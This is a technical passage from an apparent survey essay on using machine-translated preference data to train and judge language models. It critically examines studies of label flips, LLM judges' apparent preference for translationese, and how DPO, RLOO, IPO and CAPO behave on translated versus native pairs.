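Laskar and colleagues repeated their test with two weaker translators, and the differences were much larger. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model used as a judge, fell from 68.8 percent on Gemini-3-Pro's translations to 64.4 percent on Gemini-2.5-Flash's and 58.1 percent on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's. If Gemini-3-Pro's translations flipped no labels and flipped labels explained the whole drop, the other two translators would have flipped about 12 and 28 percent of labels. A rate of 28 percent is hard to believe for pairs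 that mostly depend on facts about a picture, so the bad translations probably also caused the judge to make more errors.

The Qwen3-VL models kept the same ranking under all three translators. Laskar and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings about different languages reflect how the judges behave and not translation artifacts. The ranking can't support that conclusion by itself, because one would expect a stable ranking even if many labels had flipped. Flips pull every judge's score toward 50 percent by the same factor, as they do with preferences in training data, so a better judge stays ahead of a worse one as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

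Their results for the smallest judge are better evidence that something besides flips affected the scores. With Gemini-3-Pro's translations, Qwen3-VL-2B scored between 50.5 and 55.7 percent in every language, with a variance of 1.6. With the weakest translator, the variance rose to 13.2. Flips alone would have pulled the scores toward 50, leaving them between 50 and 55.7, and scores in that range can't have a variance much above 8. The weak translations must have made the judge's choices worse, or at least more erratic, in some languages.

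### Agreement with a model's own English choices

Accuracy can also stay level while many individual choices change, because gains on some items offset losses on others. To look for such changes, Gureja and colleagues compared each model's choices on translated items with its own choices on the English originals, using a statistic called Cohen's κ (kappa):

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two sets of choices match, and p_e is the share expected to match by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a model picks the answer marked chosen on 85 percent of items in both English and Indonesian. If the two sets of choices were independent, they would match on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 percent, of items. If they actually match on 90 percent, κ is (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.61.

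No model averaged a κ of 1 across the languages. More accurate models weren't always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.6 percent accuracy, compared with 71.8 percent for Llama 3 70B, but Llama's choices changed less between languages.

Gureja and colleagues also found that most of the disagreements among six LLM judges in Indonesian were in Chat. Reasoning and Safety had fewer, which they link to the objective, verifiable answers in those categories. Label flips may be part of the reason, since an open-ended chat answer depends more on its wording than a worked solution does.

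The human annotators, by contrast, disagreed with the labels mostly in Safety. The judges seem to have treated translated refusals much as they treated English ones. This is weak evidence that the annotators were applying a different standard and that translation had not made the refusals worse. It is weak because a judge trained to favor refusals might still favor them in a poor translation.

For the same reason, κ can miss flips. If a judge prefers a funny answer in English and still prefers it in Indonesian, where the joke no longer works, the item counts as agreement in κ even though its label is now wrong. Conversely, a judge that misunderstands a sound translation may change its choice even though the label is still correct.

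### Relabeling

Native readers could separate these causes by relabeling the translated pairs. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or HelpSteer, three English datasets commonly used for preference training. The M-RewardBench check is a poor substitute. People had already validated the English items in RewardBench, so the benchmark probably contains fewer close pairs than ordinary training data and would have fewer flipped labels.

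Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, ask whether translation preserves the ranking of answers, but their comparisons don't start from English labels, so they can't show how often such labels survive. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct translate its English answers into other languages, then asked GPT-4 to compare the translations with answers Llama wrote directly in those languages. GPT-4 preferred the translation in 57 percent of 100 Spanish pairs and 79 percent of 100 Japanese pairs. The Spanish result is compatible with an even split.

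*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) covers a related task and hints at what relabeling might show. A lead annotator read model answers in English translation and labeled phrases that pushed back on the user or affirmed what the user had said. Native speakers then revised those labels while reading the original text. Both German annotators rejected labels that marked some adjectives as praise, including *bildhafte*, translated as "vivid," and *praxisnah*, translated as "practical." Starting from existing labels may have discouraged the native speakers from making changes.

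Annotators who relabel preference pairs should therefore not see the old labels. One group would judge the translated pairs and another the English originals, under the same instructions. Several people should judge each pair, as they did for the human-labeled dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), so that ordinary differences of opinion don't count as flipped labels. The translated group's extra disagreement with the old labels would estimate the damage from translation. Researchers could also score a reward model on only the pairs whose labels native readers confirmed. Any remaining gap from its English accuracy on the same pairs would come from how it handles the translated text. To measure a flip rate of around 5 percent to within two percentage points, they would need clear verdicts on about 450 translated pairs per language, and more to subtract the English disagreement with the same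 precision.

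## Whether judges and language models favor machine-translated text

If an LLM judge favors translated text regardless of quality, it can misjudge even correctly labeled pairs. It would favor the answer with more translationese, and a policy trained on its verdicts would learn to write like a translation.

In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim that LLM judges favor machine-translated text, especially in languages with little training data, and call this translationese bias. Their paper has the largest set of measurements on the question so far, but these support a weaker claim.

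### A text against its own back-translation

The main test uses Belebele, a collection of short passages with multiple-choice questions in 122 language variants. Zhang and colleagues sorted languages into high-, medium- and low-resource tiers and took ten from each, with 200 items per language. The high tier includes Korean and Finnish, and the low tier includes Zulu and Khmer.

For each item, they used NLLB-200 to translate the human text into another language (presumably English) and back. This process, called back-translation, keeps roughly the same meaning but replaces the human wording with machine-generated wording. The two versions could differ in length by at most 5 percent, since judges tend to favor longer answers. In the paper's example, the judge sees a request to write a reading test in Chinese, with the human and back-translated versions as the two answers.

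The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict counts only if it picks the same text both times. Bias severity is then

S = (pairs where the judge picks the machine version in both orders) / (pairs where it picks the same version in both orders).

Suppose a judge gives inconsistent answers on 80 of 200 pairs, consistently picks the human version on 90, and consistently picks the machine version on 30. Its severity is 30/120, or 0.25, because the inconsistent pairs are excluded. A judge that always prefers the human version scores 0, and one that picks at random scores about 0.5.

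Zhang and colleagues give the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, only as a chart. They describe its severity as minimal in high-resource languages and much higher in low-resource ones. The appendix has numbers for a different judge, the open Qwen3 model on which they built their remedy. It covers two further datasets, Aya (open-ended questions and answers) and XL-Sum (summaries of news articles). These are the averages before any fine-tuning:

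| Dataset | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.081 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| Aya | 0.091 | 0.111 | 0.272 |
| XL-Sum | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.172 |

The numbers rise from left to right in every row, as they do for GPT-4o. But they come from a version of the test in which the machine text also contains a planted error, such as a wrong answer key, so a judge can reject it for the error regardless of its style.

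In the printed examples for Aya and XL-Sum, the answer with the planted error repeats the human answer word for word apart from the error, so it isn't a back-translation. If the real test items look like this, two rows of the table show how often Qwen3 misses a false statement and have nothing to do with translationese. The Belebele example does keep the machine wording.

Even the plain back-translations printed in the paper look odd. The Chinese answer about cooking oil uses the literary words *nǎi* for "is" and *rán* for "however," which are strange results of translating into English and back. The examples may be illustrations written for the paper. If they are real items, the judge was reacting to a shift in register as much as to translationese.

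### A judge that can't read the language

Every severity in the paper's tables is below 0.5, and the highest is 0.472, for Yoruba on Aya. The judge therefore picked the human version more often than the machine version in every case for which the paper gives a number. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that judges systematically favor machine translation.

A high severity could also just mean that the judge reads the language badly. Suppose it recognizes the better text on a share k of the pairs and picks it in both orders, and on the remaining pairs it guesses afresh each time. Half of those guesses agree across the two orders, and half of the ones that agree favor the machine. Severity is then

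S = (1 − k) / (2(1 + k)).

With k = 0.7 this gives 0.088, and with k = 0.3 it gives 0.269, close to the Aya averages for high- and low-resource languages respectively. A judge with no preference for translated text would produce about the same pattern if it recognized the better answer on 70 percent of pairs in Spanish and 30 percent in Zulu.

If a judge is guessing, it adds random labeling errors to the preference data, which a developer can offset with more pairs. But if the judge really prefers translationese, its errors all favor translationese, so training on more pairs only reinforces that preference in the reward model.

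A severity above 0.5 would be good evidence of a real preference, provided that native readers preferred the human versions. Below 0.5, one would have to show that the judge's mistakes aren't guesses. The number of verdicts excluded as inconsistent would also help, because guessing produces more of them, but the tables don't include it.

### Human, but translated

Zhang and colleagues compare machine-translated text with text they call "human-authored." For most of Belebele, the human-authored text is itself a translation, because people translated the same English passages into all the other languages. Kunz and colleagues, who made the Swedish subtitle dataset, also cite Belebele as an example of a translated dataset. Zhang and colleagues briefly acknowledge that the human text may be translated in an appendix, where they define it as an original or a "high-quality translated reference."

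So in Zulu the judge compares a human translation from English with a machine's reworking of that translation. Both contain translationese, but of different kinds, so the test can still detect a preference for the machine's kind. It can't show how a judge would treat a passage originally written in Zulu, which is the comparison a developer of a Zulu reward model would care about.

English is the only language in which Belebele's human text is the original. Qwen3's severity for English was 0.072, against an average of 0.081 for the high-resource tier, so native writing did not do clearly better or worse. However, this result again comes from the version of the test with planted errors.

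Aya and XL-Sum probably contain more native writing. Aya includes questions and answers written by speakers of each language, and XL-Sum's summaries come from news stories published in each language. But international newsrooms translate and adapt one another's stories. The XL-Sum example, a Chinese summary of a Brazilian meat scandal, doesn't show whether the reporter started from Chinese notes or an English article. Zhang and colleagues don't say which of their references are translations, so neither dataset settles the question.

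If judges favor translationese, native references should lose more often than translated ones. Consistent with this, severity in low-resource languages is higher on Aya and XL-Sum than on Belebele, but in high-resource languages XL-Sum has the lowest severity of the three. The tasks also differ in length, subject, type of planted error and the languages in each tier, so I think both comparisons are weak evidence.

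### Closeness to English and predictability

Zhang and colleagues propose two reasons why a judge might favor machine-translated text. Models learn mostly from English, so they may represent other languages in a space organized around English and favor text whose representation is close to English. They may also favor text they can easily predict, as is often the case with machine translation.

To measure closeness to English, Zhang and colleagues take the model's internal representation of a text at each layer, compute its cosine similarity to the average representation of English text at that layer, and average over the layers. Call the result LAS(x). They then subtract the machine version's score from the human version's:

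CAD = LAS(x_H) − LAS(x_M).

A negative CAD means that the machine version x_M lies closer to English than the human version x_H.

To measure predictability, they give a model the English translation of a text and compute how surprising it finds the text itself, on average per token:

CSS(x) = −(1/T) Σ log P(x_t | x_en, x_<t).

Here T is the number of tokens, x_en is the English version and x_<t is everything before token t. The ratio SSR = CSS(x_M) / CSS(x_H) falls below 1 when the machine version is easier to predict. If a model gave every token of the machine version a probability of 0.5 and every token of the human version 0.25, the surprisals would be 0.69 and 1.39, and SSR would be 0.5.

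Judges chose the machine version more often when CAD was low, and the pairs in which they chose it had lower SSR values. Random guessing wouldn't produce this pattern, so it is the paper's best evidence that the judges' mistakes are partly systematic.

It is still a correlation, and a fair judge could produce it too. NLLB translates some sentences well and others badly. A language model assigns low probability to the bad translations, which also deserve to lose. The good ones are more predictable and sometimes read as well as the human version or better, so machine wins would cluster at low SSR even if the judge were simply responding to quality. Resource level could also explain the correlation, if pairs from low-resource languages have both unusual SSR values and more judging errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace the bias to particular training data, but they still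 attribute it to the two factors.

The evidence on closeness to English is also inconsistent. In the main text, the machine's win rate falls as CAD rises. In an appendix, which describes CAD as the structural divergence between a translation and its source, the win rate rises with CAD for ordinary judges. These results can't both be true under the definition above. One passage may have the sign wrong, but if the appendix is right, machine text would win more often when it was farther from English than the human text was.

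The predictability measure depends on the English text, which a judge usually doesn't see. A literal translation is easier to predict for a model that has the English, so CSS may exaggerate how predictable the machine version is to a judge reading only Zulu. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines the related question of whether judges comparing answers in different languages prefer those in high-resource languages simply because they are more predictable to models.

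An experiment that intervened on the proposed causes would be stronger evidence, and Zhang and colleagues come close to one. They trained a judge with two extra tasks, one meant to separate out closeness to English and the other predictability. Severity was 0.421 with neither task, 0.312 with the first, 0.279 with the second and 0.147 with both. But the judge's accuracy on ordinary comparisons also rose, from 87.1 to 89.2 percent, so it may have made fewer mistakes of every kind. The first task also trains the judge on back-translations, the sort of text it must reject in the test. But severity stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 whichever of seven systems supplied the back-translations, so the judge wasn't just memorizing patterns specific to NLLB.

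A cleaner test would first have native readers rate both versions of each pair. If they rated the two equally good and the judge still kept choosing the more predictable one, quality couldn't explain the choice.

### DIBJudge

Zhang and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method called DIBJudge to reduce this bias. One encoder extracts what the judge needs, and a second absorbs closeness to English and predictability. Training limits how much information the first encoder keeps and penalizes any correlation between the two, and the finished judge uses only the first. In the main comparison, severity was 0.247 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.083 with DIBJudge. Other tables put the full method at 0.031, 0.091, 0.142 and 0.147. The 0.142 comes from a different base model, Llama-3-8B, but the other differences are unexplained, so comparisons within one table are more reliable than any single value.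 DIBJudge beats ordinary fine-tuning in all the tier averages, but it is less clear how much it helps the languages with the worst bias. Zhang and colleagues claim in a figure caption that the improvements are strongest in low-resource languages, but on Belebele with planted errors, DIBJudge cut severity by 84 percent in the high tier and only 17 percent in the low one (from 0.117 to 0.097).

While checking the method, Zhang and colleagues used a simple classifier to tell human from machine text using only a judge's internal representations. It was right 82.4 percent of the time with an ordinarily fine-tuned model, and 50.3 percent of the time, no better than chance, with the part of DIBJudge that feeds the verdict. An ordinary judge therefore has the information it would need to favor translated text, but this test doesn't show whether it uses that information.

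### What models find probable in Swedish

One can also compare the probabilities a language model assigns to two texts instead of asking it for a verdict. Kunz and colleagues did this with their 600 subtitle sentences and 16 models from the LLaMA, EuroLLM and Gemma families, ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They averaged the log probability over the tokens so that longer sentences weren't at a disadvantage, and counted how often the human version was more probable than the machine version. In one setup, the input was only the Swedish sentence. In another, it also included the English original and an instruction to translate it.

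| Human version against | Swedish only | With the English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 46.0–58.3% | 32.2–48.7% |
| GPT-5 | 40.3–47.3% | 24.2–36.0% |

The ranges run from the lowest model to the highest. Kunz and colleagues write that all the models lean toward machine translation, which overstates the result in the top left cell, where seven of the 16 models preferred the human version. With 600 sentences, the margin of error is about four points, so four models in that cell were clearly above 50 percent and none was clearly below.

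An even split is still a poor result, because the annotator picked these sentences for the translationese in OPUS-MT's version and then wrote a more idiomatic one. A competent Swedish reader should prefer the human version nearly every time. In the comparison with GPT-5, the annotator judged about 40 percent of the pairs to be ties and preferred GPT-5's version in about 6 percent. A model that shared those verdicts and split the ties evenly would choose the human version about 74 percent of the time, but none of the models reached 50 percent.

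Adding the English sentence pushed every model toward the machine's version. EuroLLM-1.7B's score against OPUS-MT, for example, fell from 48.3 to 33.7 percent. This is the reason to distrust a predictability measure that includes the English text. Also giving the models some of the preceding dialogue recovered part of the loss, and the best model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-12B, reached 57.0 percent with five sentences of context.

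Larger models were generally better at avoiding OPUS-MT's translationese, but when given the English text, they tended to prefer GPT-5's versions more often than smaller models did. They were also better at rejecting outright errors than stiff phrasing. Kunz and colleagues found that without the English text, the best model in each family preferred OPUS-MT's version in only 19 to 32 percent of the cases with missing words. With the English text and ten sentences of context, the same models preferred OPUS-MT's version in 54 to 71 percent of the cases marked as direct translations. This preference is easy to overlook because the models still usually reject obviously broken translations.

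### Why DPO needn't inherit this

DPO computes its reward from the model's own probabilities, but the reward, β log(π_θ / π_ref), counts only the change from the reference model. At the start of training it is usually zero for every answer, however probable the answer is, so a model that assigns translationese a high probability does not necessarily start out rewarding it.

Suppose the reference model gives a natural Swedish answer a log probability of −60 and a stilted translation of it −50, and an annotator prefers the natural one. After some training, the policy gives them −58 and −51. The natural answer now has a reward of 2β and the translation has a reward of −β, so DPO ranks them correctly. But the translation is still about 1,100 times as probable as the natural answer (a difference of 7 in log probability), so the policy may go on writing stilted Swedish.

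A model's initial bias toward translationese can therefore persist in its output without appearing in the implicit reward. It could still affect training indirectly, for instance if a developer samples the answer pairs from that model and most of them sound translated. Methods that drop the reference model and use the average log probability as the reward don't have this protection, because their reward is the quantity Kunz and colleagues measured. That study didn't include preference training, so these conclusions come from the formula rather than from an experiment.

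### Readers of novels

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) measures what ordinary readers prefer, but only for fiction translated into English. The severity scores and the Swedish probabilities don't measure this. The researchers took the openings of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese, about 8,000 words each, and paired the published translation with one by a pipeline of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Fifteen avid readers each read both versions of two books.

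After reading whole excerpts, readers wanted to continue with the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which is compatible with an even split. At least a day later, they compared the same texts in passages of about 300 words and chose the human version in 522 of 772 judgments (68 percent), a statistically significant preference. However, they correctly identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases, and they tended to prefer the version they believed was human.

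The automatic metrics that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including LLM judges, all favored the machine translations, but readers disagreed. The texts were in English, the language that models handle best, so the judges' inability to read the language doesn't explain the disagreement.

It doesn't clearly show a preference for translationese either, since both versions are translations. Coding agents also reviewed each passage of the machine version and then the whole draft, and sent the text back for revision when they found major problems. Text that has passed review by language models should do well when other language models judge it. The judges may also favor prose written by a language model, translated or not.

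That last possibility would fit two findings. GPT-4 favored Japanese translations by Llama, while Cohere's reward model ranked translations by NLLB and similar systems below text written by a language model. Separating the explanations would require native readers and judges to rank four versions of the same content: one written by a native speaker, one written by a language model, one translated by a language model and one translated by an older system.

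## When only one of the two answers is a translation

In some preference datasets, one answer in each pair is a translation and the other comes from a model writing directly in the target language. If the translation nearly always loses, a reward model can predict most of the labels just by recognizing the translation, without using the content of either answer. Classifiers recognize translations far better than people do.

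### What a 91 percent loss rate teaches

In the pairs that Dang and colleagues built, the translated answer lost 91 percent of the time. Imagine a Bradley-Terry reward model that sees only whether an answer is a translation. It subtracts a penalty w from the score of every translated answer and does nothing else. Each pair has one translated and one direct answer, so the direct answer always leads by w, and the average loss is

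−0.91 log σ(w) − 0.09 log σ(−w).

The loss is smallest where σ(w) = 0.91, which gives w = ln(0.91/0.09), or about 2.3. The model learns this penalty whatever the answers are about.

Without a penalty the loss is 0.69, and with the best penalty it is 0.30, so this one feature removes more than half of the loss. The model would rank 91 percent of new pairs from the same source correctly, which looks like the accuracy of a good reward model. But when both answers are translations, or neither is, it gives them the same score and can't rank them. A developer would notice this only by testing the model on such pairs.

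A penalty of 2.3 can outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose a translated answer gives better advice than a direct one, and 80 percent of readers would choose it even though it reads a little stiffly. That corresponds to a lead of about 1.4. A reward model that matched those readers' preferences but also applied the penalty would score the translated answer 0.9 below the direct one and give it only a 28 percent chance of winning.

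Real reward models also take the answers' text as input, so they may not need the whole penalty. Let d be the direct answer's lead on everything except being direct, such as accuracy and detail. The direct answer then wins with probability σ(w + d). When the two answers are otherwise equally good (d = 0), this probability depends only on w, so if the translation loses half of those pairs, the right penalty is zero. But if the direct answer is better by about the same amount in nearly every pair, the labels determine only the sum w + d, and training can divide it between quality and origin in almost any way.

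A developer could cancel the average penalty by giving about ten times as much weight to the pairs that the translation won as to the others. But some of those wins may be labeling errors, and the extra weight would magnify their effect.

### Command against Command R+

The 91 percent reflects a difference between models as well as the effect of translation, because Command wrote the translated answers and the more multilingual Command R+ wrote the direct ones. But Command had the advantage of answering the original English prompts, while Command R+ answered machine translations of them in languages other than English.

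The English pairs could have served as a control, because neither answer in them is a translation. If Command's English answers had lost 75 percent of the time, the difference between the models would account for ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1, of the 2.3, leaving 1.2 for translation. This assumes Command R+ writes as well in Turkish as in English. If it writes worse in Turkish, the subtraction would underestimate the translation penalty. Dang and colleagues don't report how often Command lost in English, so readers can't do this calculation with the real number.

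The labels came from Cohere's May 2024 reward model, which scored 88.2 on the English RewardBench, fourth on the leaderboard at the time. Dang and colleagues checked it against GPT-4 Turbo on answers by Command and Command R+, with 512 randomly selected responses per language. The two agreed 87.3 percent of the time on average and 87.9 percent in English. This is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because two judges that each picked Command R+ at random 91 percent of the time would agree on 84 percent of pairs (0.91² + 0.09²). The prompts in this check came from another dataset, though, so Command R+ may have won less often there.

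Dang and colleagues then trained Aya 23 8B, an open model for 23 languages, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the model's answers to 200 prompts per language from before and after training. The table gives the shares of comparisons that the trained model won and lost, averaged over the 23 languages. The rest were ties.

| Training examples | DPO: won / lost (%) | RLOO: won / lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 43.3 / 40.6 | 46.4 / 38.9 |
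| 50,000 in 5 languages | 43.8 / 39.1 | 54.4 / 35.8 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 47.0 / 37.1 | 54.0 / 38.0 |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 50.2 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 37.0 |

RLOO is a reinforcement learning method. In this experiment the policy wrote two new answers to each prompt, Cohere's reward model scored both, and training made the higher-scoring one more likely. RLOO therefore used the prompts in the dataset but not the answers. Its results, the best in the table, show that the reward model was useful in many languages, but not whether pairing translated answers with direct ones helped.

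Only the DPO column tests the pairs. With 50,000 examples, the margin of wins over losses rose from 2.7 points for English data to 9.9 points for data in all 23 languages. The multilingual data added both more languages and the contrast between translated and direct answers. Separating their effects would require a run on the same languages with two direct answers in each pair. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits and drawbacks of translated data are hard to isolate.

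They also don't measure whether the trained model's answers contain less translationese. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo list fluency and grammar as one of four criteria, along with using the right language, answering the request and making sense. A model could therefore score higher by giving better answers in the same stilted style.

The best RLOO model also beat Gemma 1.1 7B in 69.5 percent of comparisons, Llama 3 8B in 72.4 percent and Mistral 7B in 77.5 percent. Most of that lead came from the starting model, which had already won 62.1, 66.6 and 69.0 percent before any preference training.

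A DPO policy could learn to avoid translations through very small changes to its token probabilities. Dang and colleagues set β to 0.5, so an implicit reward difference of 2.3 requires a difference of 4.6 between the two log probability ratios. That makes the ratio of the direct answer's probability to the translated one's about 100 times what it was in the reference model. Spread over a 200-token answer, this is a change of about 2 percent per token. Avoiding translationese would usually be welcome in chat, but it would hurt a user who wants a literal translation of a contract, where staying close to the English wording is part of the task.

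### Marking the translation as better

Other methods give the translated answer the opposite label. In Yang and colleagues' Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding, a model answers the same prompt in English and in another language, such as German. It then translates its English answer into German, and the translation becomes the chosen answer and the direct German answer the rejected one. No person or judge checks the individual pair, so the label relies on the assumption that the model answers better in English and that enough of that advantage survives translation.

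For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that assumption was right on average. GPT-4 scored its answers to 100 prompts from 0 to 10, and also compared 100 pairs in each language head to head:

| Language | Direct answer | Translated from English | GPT-4 preferred the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.34 | 9.32 | 57% |
| French | 6.43 | 9.17 | 60% |
| German | 4.69 | 8.96 | 70% |
| Russian | 2.21 | 7.75 | 74% |
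| Japanese | 0.76 | 7.89 | 79% |

Together with the 91 percent in Dang and colleagues' data, these results suggest that whether a translation wins depends heavily on which models wrote the two answers. Translations lost when they came from the weaker multilingual model and won when the alternative was Llama's poor German or Japanese. The translators and judges also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason not to assume the 91 percent applies to translated text in general.

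Every non-English label in this method favors the translation, even in Spanish, where GPT-4 preferred the translation in only 57 of 100 comparisons. A model that sees only the origin of an answer would therefore have no finite best weight. Its loss would keep falling as the bonus for being translated grew, so only the limits of training would keep the bonus finite. If GPT-4's verdicts had supplied the labels instead, the bonus would have been ln(0.57/0.43), about 0.3, in Spanish and 1.3 in Japanese.

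In English the labels are reversed, so the chosen answer is the one Llama wrote in English and the rejected one is its translation of an answer from another language. GPT-4 agreed with these labels 72 percent of the time. A model trained on both sets can't fit them by always preferring translations, but it could fit them by preferring answers that were first written in English. That might lead it to organize German answers as well as English ones, or to fill its German with English constructions, and the labels reward both.

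Yang and colleagues trained Llama in two rounds on 1,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, using DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the model's average win rate rose from 14.7 to 22.2 percent. In English, the win rate rose from 24.9 to 34.1 percent even though the chosen answers were the model's own, so something in the rejected translations evidently helped.

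Outside English, most of the gain probably came from imitating the translated answers rather than from rejecting the direct ones. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to imitate its translated English answers, without using any rejected answers. Averaging their results over the four other languages, I get 12.2 percent before training, 17.4 after imitation and 19.2 after two rounds of the full method. Imitation alone thus produced about three quarters of the improvement. In German, it scored slightly higher than the full method, 16.7 percent against 16.0. The comparison isn't exact, because the imitation run passed over its data three times and used a higher learning rate.

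Some of the improvement also came from learning to answer in the right language. Llama often answered Russian and Japanese prompts in another language, which explains some of its very low scores there. A translation into Russian is nearly always in Russian, so the model learns from the label to match the prompt's language. After one round of training that included no Japanese, GPT-4 preferred translated Japanese answers much less often, and Yang and colleagues link this to fewer answers in the wrong language. But language choice can't explain all of the improvement, because Qwen2-7B-Instruct seldom answered in the wrong language and its average win rate still rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent.

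The label becomes less reliable as the method succeeds. By the second round, the model's direct German and Russian answers had improved and GPT-4 preferred the translations less often than before, but the method still marks every translation as better. In a language where the model already writes as well as it does in English, the two answers would be about equally good, and a model could learn only their origin from the label.

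This is clearer in mathematics. Yang and colleagues kept only problems that Llama had solved correctly in English, so the chosen answer was a translation of a correct solution, but the direct answer could be correct too. Before training, Llama solved 45.6 percent of a set of test problems in Spanish, and it presumably did better on problems it could solve in English. A large share of the Spanish pairs may therefore have contained two correct solutions, one of which was preferred only because it was translated. Accuracy in Spanish still rose to 64.0 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for imitation. Naturalness matters little on such a test, so the score wouldn't reflect any harm to style.

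The other tests didn't check for it either. Yang and colleagues compared models using two prompts that asked GPT-4 about quality, relevance and the right language, but not about fluency, and they report no ratings by native readers. In an appendix they argue that translationese shouldn't distort the results, because their training data and the benchmarks came from different translators and because language models translate fluently. The use of different translators would address a worry that the model had learned one translator's habits and was then tested on them, but not whether the answers sound natural or whether the judge favors machine-translated text in general. To support the claim about fluency, they cite earlier work instead of testing their own translations, which they concede in their limitations section may contain artifacts.

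The method is most attractive for languages that a model writes badly, but the model may also translate badly into them. In Swahili, two rounds with Llama's own translations raised its win rate, now judged by GPT-4o, only from 1.0 to 2.1 percent. With Google Translate, it reached 3.5 percent. In Thai, Llama's own translations raised the win rate from 2.8 to 28.1 percent.

### Corrected translations against raw ones

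A developer who wants to teach translation quality can use pairs in which both texts translate the same source. Professional translators often correct machine output before publication, a step called post-editing. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) treats the corrected version as the chosen answer and the raw output as the rejected one. The two versions have nearly the same content, so the label can't be due to a stronger author, as it might be with Command R+.

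Post-editing also avoids the difficulty of choosing between translations when one is more fluent and another more faithful, since an editor who rewrites a sentence has already decided what was wrong with it. Berger and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators were less consistent when ranking translations than when rating each on a five-point scale.

Berger and colleagues trained the open model Tower-Base to translate from English, using about 7,000 German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 Russian ones from Microsoft Office. Editors had left the translation unchanged in 6.4 percent of the German examples and 56.7 percent of the Russian ones. The model can't learn a preference from two identical texts, although it can still learn to imitate the text.

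As with Yang and colleagues' data, every label points the same way, and here the training method takes account of it. Berger and colleagues used IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss for one pair is

( log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − 1/(2β) )².

Unlike DPO's loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows, this loss is smallest when the gap is exactly 1/(2β). With the chosen β = 0.1, that gap is 5, and widening it further increases the loss.

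To see what the model had learned, Berger and colleagues counted how often it gave the post-edit a higher average log probability than the raw translation. The share rose from 57.8 to 69.9 percent on the German test set with fine-tuning on the post-edits followed by IPO, and from 59.5 to 68.4 percent on the Russian test set with fine-tuning followed by a combination of IPO and further imitation. The Russian test set was small, and by their criterion only the change on the Russian training data was significant.

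Fine-tuning alone did much less, bringing the German figure to 61.7 percent and lowering the Russian one to 57.2. The raw translation shares most of its words with the correction, so raising the probability of the correction also raises the probability of the raw translation and its errors. Showing the model the raw translation as the rejected answer let training separate the two.

Automatic quality scores also improved. On XCOMET-XL, a neural metric, the raw German translations scored 92.8, the human corrections 95.6 and the best trained model 95.9. These scores do not show that the model translates better than the editors, because the same metric was used to decide when to stop training, which favors the model, and no person compared the outputs. Adding preference training to fine-tuning improved scores on two other metrics as well.

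Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, used much less data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 post-edited pairs, 100 for each of eight languages, including Arabic and Vietnamese. In one German example, the raw translation calls a man a *Feigling und Turncoat*, with the English word left untranslated, and the editor changed this to *Feigling und Verräter* ("coward and traitor"). The rest of the sentence is identical, so the label concerns only that word. In another printed example, the German sentence is the same on both sides.

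CAPO is also the name of their training method, which drops DPO's reference model and adds a ratio to the loss:

−log σ( β(log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)) + α · log π(y_w | x) / log π(y_l | x) ).

Here π is the policy and α is 2. Pokharel and colleagues report that CAPO ranked the post-edit above the raw translation more often than DPO did, by an average of 16 percent. CAPO did worse in English, perhaps because all the training pairs were translations out of English.

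They describe the ratio as a measure of confidence that grows when the model favors the chosen answer. The ratio actually shrinks, because log probabilities are negative. If the chosen answer has a log probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, the model favors the rejected answer, yet the ratio is 1.2. If the two values are swapped, the ratio is 0.83. In either case the extra term adds roughly 2. With β = 0.1, for example, the expression inside σ is 1.4 in the first case and 2.7 in the second, so it is positive whichever answer the model prefers. An accuracy figure that counted the extra term as part of the reward would be inflated. The extra term could also explain why CAPO's training loss was lower than DPO's from the start.

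Pokharel and colleagues also found that CAPO's gain over DPO tended to be larger in languages where the editors had changed more of the text. That makes sense if heavier edits give a clearer signal, but a correlation of −0.47 across eight languages could easily arise by chance.

A model trained on post-edits learns to avoid the errors that editors correct, such as a leftover English word or a wrong term. Some of those corrections are specific to the job. Translators working on Microsoft Office have to follow its established vocabulary, and a reward model that learned to favor that vocabulary could penalize a natural Russian word in an ordinary conversation. The task also differs, because an editor checks a translation against its source, while a chatbot answering a Russian user's question has no English original to match.

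These pairs also can't teach a model to prefer native writing over translation, because neither text is native. Toral found that post-edited text stays simpler and closer to the source language than a human translation from scratch. If an English sentence structure survives the editing, it appears in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the label doesn't teach the model to avoid it.

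## Reward models trained on translated comparisons

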